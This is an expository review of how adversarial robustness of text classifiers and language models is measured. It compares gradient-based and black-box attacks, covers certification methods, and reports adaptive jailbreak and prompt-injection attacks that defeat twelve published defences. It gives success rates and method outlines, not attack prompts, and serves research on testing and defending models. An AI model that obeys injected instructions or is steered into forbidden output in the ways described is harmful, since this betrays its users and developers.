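Two other results from the paper compare attacks on the same target. On the three local models, attacks that moved the embeddings by gradient and then looked for the nearest word succeeded only 24% to 41% of the time. Like the paper's white-box attack, they computed gradients, but they could not misspell words or test several changes before choosing one. The researchers also sent texts from the white-box attack to the commercial services. On long film reviews, at most 31% of these texts fooled Microsoft's service, while the black-box attack, which queried the service directly, succeeded every time.

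### TextGrad against black-box attacks on BERT

In 2022, Hou and colleagues tested TextGrad against much stronger competing attacks. One was a greedy black-box attack that used TextGrad's lists of candidate words. HotFlip used the same kind of list, so we can compare three searches over similar options. Each attack could change up to 25% of the words, and the black-box attacks could make up to 2,000 queries per text. The table gives their success rates against ordinary BERT models.

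| Task | HotFlip (gradient) | Greedy (black-box) | TextGrad, one attempt (gradient) | TextGrad, up to ten restarts (gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 56.1% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 54.4% | 88.2% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| The same task, smaller dataset (RTE) | 45.5% | 60.7% | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 48.1% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
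| News topics (AG News) | 49.3% | 60.4% | 68.9% | 74.5% |

With restarts, TextGrad beat the greedy attack on all five tasks, by an average of 7.9 percentage points. With a single attempt, its average lead was 3.8 points, and it did worse than the greedy attack on QNLI. Restarts therefore account for about half of the lead, and a black-box attack can also restart from different random choices.

The two gradient-based attacks differed by far more than this. On film reviews, HotFlip's success rate was 37 points below TextGrad's and 32 below the greedy attack's. Without restarts or random sampling, TextGrad's success rate fell to 78.3%, lower than that of any of the five black-box attacks in the study. HotFlip succeeded 56% of the time here, compared with 2% in the earlier test. Both tests used the same collection of film reviews, but the classifiers were different, and the earlier rules allowed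 far fewer substitutes and at most two changes.

TextGrad used more compute than the black-box attacks. One attempt takes as much compute as about 1,200 queries, and with restarts the average exceeded the 2,000 queries the black-box attacks were allowed. A greedy attack also rarely uses its full allowance on a short text. TextFooler, for example, had averaged only 166 queries on short reviews.

TextGrad's lead was relatively large when the attacks could change very few words. With a limit of 5% of the words, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of film reviews, BAE on 20.1% and the greedy attack on 18.0%. In a 20-word review, 5% is one word. With 50 candidates for each word, there are only 1,000 possible texts, so a black-box attack could have tried them all within its 2,000 queries. The greedy attack did worse because it chose which word to change before comparing substitutes.

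Hou and colleagues also attacked models trained to resist particular attacks. The next table gives attack success rates on film reviews for an ordinary BERT model, one trained on examples from TextFooler and one trained on examples from TextGrad. The last column is calculated from the accuracies they report. BBA is a black-box attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which texts are worth trying next.

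| Attack | Ordinary model | Trained on TextFooler | Trained on TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (black-box) | 82.8% | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| BBA (black-box) | 86.0% | 65.8% | not reported |
| BERT-Attack (black-box) | 86.4% | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| BAE (black-box) | 86.6% | 77.5% | 48.8% |
| GBDA (gradient) | 85.7% | 79.7% | not reported |
| TextGrad (gradient) | 93.5% | 81.8% | 37.1% |

In the middle column, TextFooler succeeds 43.6% of the time and TextGrad 81.8%, but most of this 38-point difference need not be due to gradients. BAE reaches 77.5% without them, so 34 of those points can come simply from using an attack that was not used in training the model. BBA takes its substitutes from the same source as TextFooler, and searching that source differently was enough to raise the success rate by 22 points.

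The last column shows the same effect in reverse. The model trained on TextGrad is most accurate under TextGrad, at 50.6%, and least accurate under BERT-Attack, at 27.6%. A tester who ran only TextGrad, the gradient-based attack, would have overestimated the model's robustness. In both cases, accuracy is highest under the attack that supplied the training examples.

On the ordinary model, GBDA did slightly worse than BAE and BERT-Attack, though the comparison is only approximate because GBDA has no fixed perturbation set. GBDA did much worse than two other attacks on a model defended with ASCC, which trains a model on altered embeddings. It succeeded on 27.7% of film reviews, while BBA succeeded on 91.7% and TextGrad on 92.0%. A tester with only GBDA would have put the model's accuracy under attack at about 64%, but TextGrad reduced it to 7%. By the rule researchers use for images, a white-box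 attack that does this much worse than a black-box one is probably not working properly.

Other attacks slightly outperformed TextGrad in some tests. BBA had a success rate of 74.7% on the ordinary news classifier, compared with TextGrad's 74.5%, and GBDA did slightly better than TextGrad on two of the defended models for RTE. Hou and colleagues say they did not try combining TextGrad with black-box attacks. A combined score would have given a tighter upper bound on robustness than any one attack and shown how many texts only the gradient-based attack could break.

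The texts differed in quality, and TextGrad's did better on one measure, perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing. On film reviews, TextGrad's successful texts had an average perplexity of 266, compared with 287 for BAE and 428 for the greedy attack. TextGrad optimises for fluency and picks the successful text with the lowest perplexity, while the greedy attack has no such step. A fluent text may still have been changed in a way that alters the correct answer.

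### Model size

Larger models are usually more accurate, but they don't reliably withstand attacks better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews, then used three attacks that add tokens to the end of each text. GCG is the gradient-guided search described earlier. BEAST is a black-box attack that builds its suffix one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions. The third attack tries random tokens.

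On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. The effect of size on Pythia was similarly uneven for BEAST and the random attack, so the unevenness isn't limited to attacks that use gradients.

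The experiment can't show which attack was stronger, because BEAST added 25 tokens and GCG only ten. The trend for each attack is still meaningful, since the attack's rules stayed the same as the models grew. Howe and colleagues also found that success rose smoothly as they gave an attack more compute, so a comparison at a single compute budget can depend heavily on which budget the researchers chose.

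### Counting the cost on chat models

In 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on the basis of compute. They tested ten models and ran both gradient-based and black-box attacks on nine of them. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the goal was to make a chat model comply with 200 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

The gradient-based attack was GCG, which added 20 tokens to the request. One black-box attack, PAIR, had a second language model rewrite the request after each failure. The other, JailBroken, chose at random from eight ready-made tricks, such as asking the model to play a role. Each attack ran for up to ten steps. The table gives each attack's success rate after ten steps and the average compute, in trillions of operations, that it had used by the time it succeeded on half of the requests.

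| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | JailBroken success | GCG compute to 50% | JailBroken compute to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% | 399.7 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | 98% | 86% | not reached | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189.0 | 24.5 |

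GCG had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, on all nine models, and used the most compute. The compute GCG needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, while JailBroken's rose 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size gives strong protection against compute-heavy attacks like GCG but little against templates that need little compute.

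Part of this difference comes from the compute each step takes. GCG runs the target model on 128 candidate texts per step, so its compute rises almost in proportion to the model's size. JailBroken needs only one reply from the target per step, plus a verdict from a judge model whose size stays the same. Much of the 20-fold increase would therefore appear even if GCG needed no more steps on the larger model. Success rates after ten steps don't depend on the compute per step, and GCG's still falls more on the larger model, from 99% to 73%, than JailBroken's, which falls from 99% to 94%.

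Most of GCG's computation also goes into checking candidates. Ehghaghi and colleagues count 128 forward passes per step for this, plus the equivalent of three more to compute and process the gradient. The gradient therefore accounts for about 2% of that computation. A black-box attack could check 128 random candidates with almost the same computation, but the study did not include one. It compares GCG with completely different strategies, so its results don't show how much the gradient helped.

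Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which ran for 1,000 rounds in *Talking Nonsense*. JailBroken uses templates that people wrote because they tend to work, and its measured compute leaves out the effort of finding them. The perturbation sets also differ, since GCG adds a short suffix to the intact request while PAIR may rewrite the whole request. The results help show which attack currently needs the least compute, but they don't show that a longer gradient search would find fewer errors than the other attacks.

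The two kinds of attack can nevertheless produce the same ranking of models by safety. The study included four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of training. Under all three attacks, the version trained on example answers was the most resistant, each of two later rounds of training made it less resistant, and the original model, before any of this training, was the least resistant.

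On Qwen3, extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and JailBroken's from 86% to 83%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used natural-language prompts and so did not prepare the model for GCG's strings of odd tokens. That would explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why GCG's success rate nearly doubled. Successful attacks on the original model may have been harder for GCG to find even though no fewer existed, in which case a longer run would narrow the gap. GCG ran for only ten steps, so the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a real loss of robustness.

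## Tests in which the right answer is known

Comparing two attacks shows which one finds more errors, but not how many errors both miss. To measure that, a tester needs cases with a known answer. The tester can use inputs known to have an adversarial example, so that every time the attack finds none, it has missed one. The tester can also establish the model's robust accuracy by other means and compare it with the attack's result.

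### Planted errors

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test of this kind for image classifiers. The tester converts a defended model into a two-class classifier for which every test image has at least one adversarial example, then runs the original evaluation's attack on it. For one published defence, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. After the researchers properly froze some of the network's layers and raised the number of gradient steps from 20 to 75, the attack found one for every image. The original attack's failures were therefore weak evidence that the defence worked.

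Passing the test is less informative than failing it. Some poor evaluations also passed, perhaps because the planted examples were easier to find than the real ones.

### A rare token in GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in 2023, after an experiment with ambiguous results. They had tried to make models produce toxic phrases in a chat, using two gradient-based attacks, GBDA and ARCA. When the attacks could add 30 tokens after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2 but only 8% against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such output. GBDA's success rates were 16% and 1%. The low rates against Vicuna could mean either that it was robust or that the attacks were too weak to break it.

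ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) updates one token at a time. It averages gradients over several random tokens to shortlist candidates, then scores each candidate exactly to choose one. Jones and colleagues designed it to search for a prompt and an output together, such as a French prompt that GPT-2 continues in English. In such a search, the gradient at an output token does not reflect how likely that token is to follow the text before it. ARCA computes this probability exactly and uses averaged gradients to estimate the rest of the score.

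To find out whether such attacks were strong enough, Carlini and colleagues built test cases as follows:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it and record GPT-2's next token each time. If there are too many possible sequences, try a million random ones.
3. Keep the text if the next token is almost always the same but occasionally different. "Barack" usually leads to "Obama", but "The first name [Barack" probably leads to a closing bracket.
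4. Make the rarest of these next tokens the target, and ask the attack to find any sequence that produces it.

The chosen targets appeared about once in a million sequences. The attacks could fill 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and target length also varied. The table shows average pass rates over eight sets of tests, including runs that allowed the attacks more tokens than the original problem did.

| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
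|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Only a small fraction of the possible token sequences were solutions, but there were still many of them, and the attack needs to find only one. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences. If one in a million works, about 2,500 of them are solutions. At the same rate, there are about $10^{41}$ ten-token solutions.

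Brute force scores 100% by construction, because the targets came from brute-force search. A new random search of a million sequences would find a one-in-a-million target about 63% of the time, still far above ARCA's 11.1%. However, a million runs of the model is a generous allowance, and the experiment did not equalise compute.

Both attacks that failed were white-box, while brute force needs only the model's outputs. Access to gradients therefore did not make the test reliable. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacks work fairly well on the tasks they were designed for. In this test, the attacks had to control the output from a distance because fixed text separated their tokens from the target. The researchers used only GPT-2 because brute force required too much computation on larger models.

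### Images and a conjecture about text

The same researchers also attacked four models that accept images as well as text. They used projected gradient descent to find an image that would make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase, and they succeeded every time on all four. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, connects an image encoder to Vicuna without retraining Vicuna itself, so the image attack always worked on a language model that had resisted nearly all the text attacks.

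This does not prove that a text with the same effect exists, because an image reaches the language model as a series of vectors that need not match the embedding of any token. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjecture that a better text attack might make an aligned model produce harmful output.

Zou and colleagues confirmed it later that year. Their GCG attack made Vicuna produce an exact harmful sentence or phrase in 88% of cases and did the same to Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, in 57%. GBDA never succeeded on either model. Both attacks use gradients and both could change 20 tokens, so GBDA failed because the attack was weak, not because the models were robust. But these figures can't show how many solutions GCG misses, because nobody knows whether any prompt would make Llama 2 produce the other 43% of the phrases.

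Carlini and colleagues wrote that new attacks should "at a minimum, pass our tests to be considered reliable". Researchers still lack a common way to compare such attacks. *TROPT* (2026) presents a software framework for them and calls for standard implementations and comparisons to make progress easier to track.

### Recovering a known input

Another test with a planted solution is to run a model on a known input, give a search method only the output, and check whether it recovers the exact input. *GPT, But Backwards* describes this test and introduces SODA, a gradient-based search method for it. The search method normally receives the model's scores for every possible output token. In practice, no two inputs produce the same scores, so there is only one right answer.

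SODA keeps a weight for every vocabulary token at each position and adjusts the weights using gradients. It also shrinks them towards zero at each step and restarts from time to time. On a small model trained on children's stories, it recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method. The comparison included GCG and ARCA and gave the slower methods similar amounts of computing time. All three methods have the same access to the model, so their results depend heavily on how each method uses that access.

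Success also fell quickly as inputs became longer. On the small model, SODA recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs but 13.6% of ten-token inputs. The rate fell from 93.7% to 0.2% on the smallest GPT-2, and from 42.4% to 0% on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. A solution existed every time, so a tester can't assume a search that works on short inputs will work on slightly longer ones. An ordinary robustness test is easier in one respect, because any error counts and there may be many.

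### Checking every version

If a perturbation set is small enough, a tester can run the model on every text in it. This gives the exact robust accuracy and requires only the model's labels. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small convolutional networks that classified sentences from film reviews. They compared the results with accuracy under HotFlip, a gradient-based attack that ranks edits by a first-order estimate of their effect on the loss.

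In one test, up to three characters could change, each to a character on a neighbouring key. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" had 2,951 allowed versions, and the most for any sentence was 1,436,026. In the other test, up to three words could change to synonyms from a database, and no sentence had more than 5,136 versions.

| Allowed changes | Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Every version checked |
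|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Characters | On HotFlip's examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Characters | With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Synonyms | On HotFlip's examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Synonyms | With interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

On character changes, HotFlip overestimated the second model's robust accuracy by 49 percentage points. For 53.2% of the test sentences, that model was right on the original but wrong on at least one allowed version. HotFlip found such an error for only 4.1% of the test sentences, or about one in thirteen of those that had one. On the ordinary model, it found an error for 62% of the sentences that had one. HotFlip also ranked the second model slightly above the third, although the third was nearly three times as robust.

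With synonyms, HotFlip was never off by more than 2.2 points. The sets were much smaller, so there were fewer errors to miss. For example, it missed that changing "rarely provides" to "rarely gives" turned a positive prediction negative.

A later comparison was much more favourable to the attack. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) tested Charmer, which queries the model without using gradients. The attack could insert, delete or replace one character, which gave up to 85,686 versions of a news story. In twelve comparisons across four datasets, accuracy under Charmer was never more than 0.2 percentage points above the exact robust accuracy.

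A good search without gradients can therefore find nearly every error when only one edit is allowed. The two studies used different models and different numbers of edits, so they do not show that Charmer is better than HotFlip in general. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed two edits, the exhaustive check ran out of time, so there was no exact figure to compare with the attack's result.

### Proving a minimum with interval bounds

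Long texts make exhaustive checking impossible much sooner. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed every word in a film review to change to one of up to eight similar words. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions. They used interval bound propagation (IBP) to cover all the versions at once:

1. For each word, collect its embedding and those of its permitted substitutes. Record the smallest and largest value of each number in these embeddings. The resulting ranges form a box that contains all the permitted words.
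2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could take for any point in the box. Repeat this for every layer.
3. Compare the lowest possible score for the right label with the highest possible score for each wrong label. If the right label still wins, no permitted combination of substitutes can change the answer.

Many layers compute weighted sums of their inputs. If input $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest possible value of $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ is

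$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j\, l_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j\, u_j$$

The calculation finds the lowest value by taking the low end of the range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative. Swapping the ends gives the highest value. Jia and colleagues also derived bounds for the multiplications in LSTMs and for attention, a mechanism that weighs words against one another.

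This can fail to certify a robust model. Suppose, for example, that each embedding has two numbers, "good" is at (3, 2), and its only substitute, "fine", is at (1, 0). The box covers 1 to 3 for the first number and 0 to 2 for the second. A model classifies the text as positive if its score is above zero.

| Model's score | Score for "good" | Score for "fine" | Lowest score in the box | Certified? |
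|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| First number minus second | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |

Both models are right on both words. The second model gets no certificate because the box also includes the point (1, 2), which is not a word. In a real network, every layer can add points that no real input produces, and the final ranges may be too wide to prove anything.

The remedy is to train the model so that its ranges stay narrow. Jia and colleagues added the highest possible loss in the box to the training objective, and trained a layer to arrange the embeddings of similar words so that they fit a box more closely. Huang and colleagues also trained with interval bounds to produce the third model in each half of their table. Because their rules allowed only a few changes, they replaced the box at the input with a tighter shape that excluded most texts with many changes.

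Training of this kind lowers accuracy on unaltered text. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network scored 81% on such reviews, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The certificates are quick to compute. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues took more than three hours on the same reviews.

### Bracketing robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is at most the accuracy under attack and at least the certified accuracy. If a model scores 60% under attack and has a certified accuracy of 35%, its robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. For the 25% of inputs in the gap, the attack found no error, but the proof method could not rule one out. Some of those inputs may have errors that the attack missed, and others may be robust even though the method can't prove it.

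The next table gives such brackets for Jia and colleagues' film-review network after three kinds of training, and for one of Abad Rocamora and colleagues' news classifiers with one character edit.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews, trained on random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Film reviews, trained with interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
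| News topics, one character edit | 62.2% | 38.8% |

For the third model, the two methods agree to within a percentage point, so neither the attack nor the proof can be far wrong. The second model's robust accuracy could be close to zero or as high as 35%. A tester with only the attack result could not tell these two situations apart.

The news classifier is a rare case in which the exact figure is also known. Checking every version gave a robust accuracy of 62.07%, so almost the whole gap came from the proof method. That method was LipsLev, an alternative to IBP by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. It calculates the most that one character edit can reduce the right label's lead over another label. If the lead is 2.5 and one edit can reduce it by at most 1, two edits can't change the answer. IBP certified only 29.1% on the same model. It did better than LipsLev on other models but could not handle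 two edits.

### Why certificates rarely settle the matter

Useful certificates usually require a model built or trained for certification, so they are little help in testing an existing model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained small networks on film-review sentences in the ordinary way. These networks scored 86% to 89% on unaltered text, but their certified accuracy was 0%. The versions designed for certification scored only 63% to 67%, on a task where always giving the same answer would score 55.7%.

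A certificate also covers only the changes in its perturbation set. Of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 had no permitted substitute. Their certificates do not cover inserted words, deleted words or new sentence structures, so a model with high certified accuracy may still fail on an ordinary paraphrase.

Deep models are also harder to certify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. A different method in the same paper certified 76.45% of film reviews. LipsLev does not cover transformers, the family that includes BERT and almost all current language models. There is no general limit on how much a small change to a standard transformer's input can alter its output. Tokenizers are another obstacle because they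 merge characters into larger units before the model processes them.

Research on larger models has therefore turned to randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on closed models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large language models. The system first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and discards the rest. It then makes copies of the shortened text with random words replaced by synonyms, drops copies whose meaning seems to differ from the main group's, and takes a majority vote on the classifications of the remaining copies.

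The proof limits how far an attacker can shift the vote. Suppose the shortened text has $n$ words, each copy leaves $s$ of them unchanged, and the attacker may alter $d$ words. The chance that a copy keeps at least one altered word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

The system certifies its answer if the leading label is ahead by more than $2\gamma\Delta$ after allowing for sampling error. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how well the synonyms preserve the meaning. If three of ten words are kept and $\gamma = 1$, certifying the answer against one altered word requires a lead of more than 60 percentage points. Two altered words would require a lead of 107 points, which is impossible. If $\gamma = 0.5$, a lead of 54 points is enough for two altered words.

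The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the value of $\gamma$. It also requires that an altered word have no influence on the copies in which it is replaced. *CluCERT* replaces a word with a synonym, so an altered word can still affect the copy unless it leads to the same synonym as the original. Even if the bound holds, it applies only with high probability, and to the whole system of shortening, rewording and voting. The language model inside that system may still change its answer when a user replaces a single word.

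## Published defences tested again with stronger attacks

Most defences for language models lack a useful robustness certificate. Their designers usually report accuracy under attack or an attack success rate, but a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers can check these figures by running a stronger attack on the same defence, as Athalye and colleagues did for image classifiers in 2018. Similar tests of text defences have since often produced much worse figures than the published ones.

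### How extreme confidence misleads an attack

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A softmax function, like the one in GBDA, divides the logits by a temperature $T$, normally 1, and turns them into probabilities. Lowering the temperature raises the model's confidence in the same answer. The label with the highest logit always gets the highest probability, so changing the temperature never changes a prediction.

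Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, used this fact to build a defence they knew to be worthless. They took a DeBERTa model that classified film-review sentences and lowered its temperature after training. Its average confidence on unaltered sentences rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, and its accuracy stayed at 88.96%. They also made an underconfident copy by raising the temperature until both labels always scored almost exactly 50%. The table shows accuracy under four attacks.

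| Attack | Original model | Overconfident copy | Underconfident copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.21% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 20.98% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 25.17% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 32.18% |

The overconfident copy and the original give the same label to every possible text, so any text that fools one also fools the other, and their robust accuracy is identical. A tester with only TextFooler would have wrongly concluded that the copy was three times as robust as the original.

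The copy differs only in how much information its scores give. TextFooler chooses words and substitutes by measuring how far the score for the right label falls. Suppose the logit for "positive" leads the logit for "negative" by 3.5, and one substitution cuts the lead to 2. At a temperature of 1, the score for "positive" falls from 0.971 to 0.881, so the attack keeps the substitution. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 35 and 20, and both scores are within about two billionths of 1. Single-precision arithmetic stores both as exactly 1, so the attack can't measure any drop. With only two labels, lowering the temperature doesn't change the order of the scores before rounding, so rounding probably explains much of the damage to the attack.

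Raina and colleagues measured how overconfidence affected the attacks' first step, which ranks the words in a sentence by importance. They compared each attack's rankings on the original model with its rankings on the overconfident copy. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. On the overconfident copy, the attacks were therefore changing words in an order only weakly related to the words' importance to the original model.

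The same problem affects gradients. If $m$ is the right label's lead in a two-label model, the gradient of that label's probability $P$ is

$$\nabla P = \frac{P(1-P)}{T}\,\nabla m$$

As $P$ approaches 1, the factor $1-P$ approaches 0. In the example above, lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the gradient at the original text more than four trillion times smaller.

Raina and colleagues argue that extreme confidence misleads white-box and black-box attacks alike. Their experiments directly support only the claim about black-box attacks, because all four attacks in the table search by checking the model's scores. They call DeepWordBug a white-box attack, but Gao and colleagues designed it as a black-box one. Because black-box attacks are misled too, a tester can't avoid gradient masking just by choosing an attack that doesn't use gradients. A label-only attack would be unaffected, because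 dividing the logits by the temperature doesn't change the predicted labels. A white-box tester can also avoid the problem by attacking the logits before that division.

An older study gives less reason to worry about masking. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested a defence from image research that trains a network on another network's softened outputs. The defence made text classifiers only slightly more robust. The paper suggests this was because the attack used gradients only to rank words, so the gradients' exact values hardly mattered. The two findings may be compatible, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor preserves the ranking until the numbers are too small for the computer to tell apart. Raina and colleagues' models were extremely confident, which may have made their gradients that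 small.

### False robustness from adversarial training

Some training methods accidentally have the same effect as lowering a model's temperature, which developers are unlikely to do just to improve a test score. Raina and colleagues discovered this when they adapted DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image research. The resulting model had an average confidence of 99.97% and an accuracy of 56.54% under the TextFooler attack.

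They traced the confidence to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales every training update to the same length. Without it, average confidence was 96.98%, about the same as after ordinary training. Adding the step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised confidence to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%. This is likely because ordinary updates shrink as a model learns its training examples, whereas normalised updates keep pushing the logits further apart.

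To remove the effect, Raina and colleagues gave each model a new temperature, chosen so that its probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. They attacked the recalibrated model and then tried the resulting texts on the original. The next table shows the original model's accuracy under the attack with and without this change. PGD and ASCC are adversarial training methods that alter embeddings.

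| Model | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.11% | 20.05% |
| Overconfident copy | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |
| PGD with normalisation | 58.02% | 17.73% | 67.02% | 25.74% |
| ASCC with normalisation | 54.32% | 15.13% | 67.43% | 26.80% |
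| Trained on DeepWordBug's examples | 22.36% | 22.36% | 37.43% | 37.45% |

After recalibration, DDi-AT was only half a percentage point better than ordinary training under TextFooler and less than three points better under DeepWordBug. But some of its robustness was real. A version that took more gradient steps to find each training example kept 31.21% accuracy under PWWS after recalibration, against 20.42% for the ordinary model. The model in the last row hardly changed, so overconfidence does not explain its smaller gains.

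Recalibration can also fail. For the underconfident copy, the fitted temperature left accuracy under DeepWordBug at 31.52%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack did best, which lowered accuracy to 21.98%. This search is slower because it repeats the attack at each temperature.

A transfer attack, which tests the defended model on texts that fool an ordinary one, seems a simpler check. When Raina and colleagues tried this on DDi-AT, accuracy was 52.47% with TextFooler's texts and 48.53% with DeepWordBug's. Both figures are lower than those from attacking DDi-AT directly, which is a warning sign that image researchers look for. But they are also far above the figures after recalibration, so the transfer attack could have alerted a tester to the problem but would have greatly understated it.

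The effect varies with the task. Overconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79% on classifying news by topic, but only from 5.77% to 16.62% on classifying tweets by emotion.

Raina and colleagues also propose a defence that uses a very high temperature during training, which forces the model to push its logits further apart to fit the training examples. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same training at the usual temperature. They describe this gain as genuine. Recalibration rules out one false explanation for it, but 26.83% is still only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because it comes from a single attack.

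### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for chatbots and AI agents mostly target two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for the user. Researchers often test such defences on a static test set, a fixed collection of attack texts that they reuse on every model.

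Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences again with adaptive attacks. Most of the original tests had found attack success rates near zero. The defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers or instructions to the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect and block attacks.
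- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that an attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

All the attacks follow the same loop. They propose texts, score the defended system's responses, select the most promising texts and use them to propose better ones. The table shows how the attacks differ.

| Attack | Source of new texts | What it needs from the target | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
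| Gradient-based | GCG's token swaps | Weights | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that trains on its own scores | Output probabilities | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | Generated text, plus the detector's confidence where there is one | The other eight |
| People | More than 500 contestants | A view of the agent's actions and the result | The same eight |

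For each defence, Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work. They placed no tight limit on compute, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much compute that would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated judges make mistakes.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and in 98% of cases against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, whose designers had reported a 2% success rate for the same benchmark's static attacks.

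That benchmark, AgentDojo, gives an AI agent office tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of its cases to compare one static attack with their search, which could make up to 800 queries per case. The table shows attack success rates for two of the four models they tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
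|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

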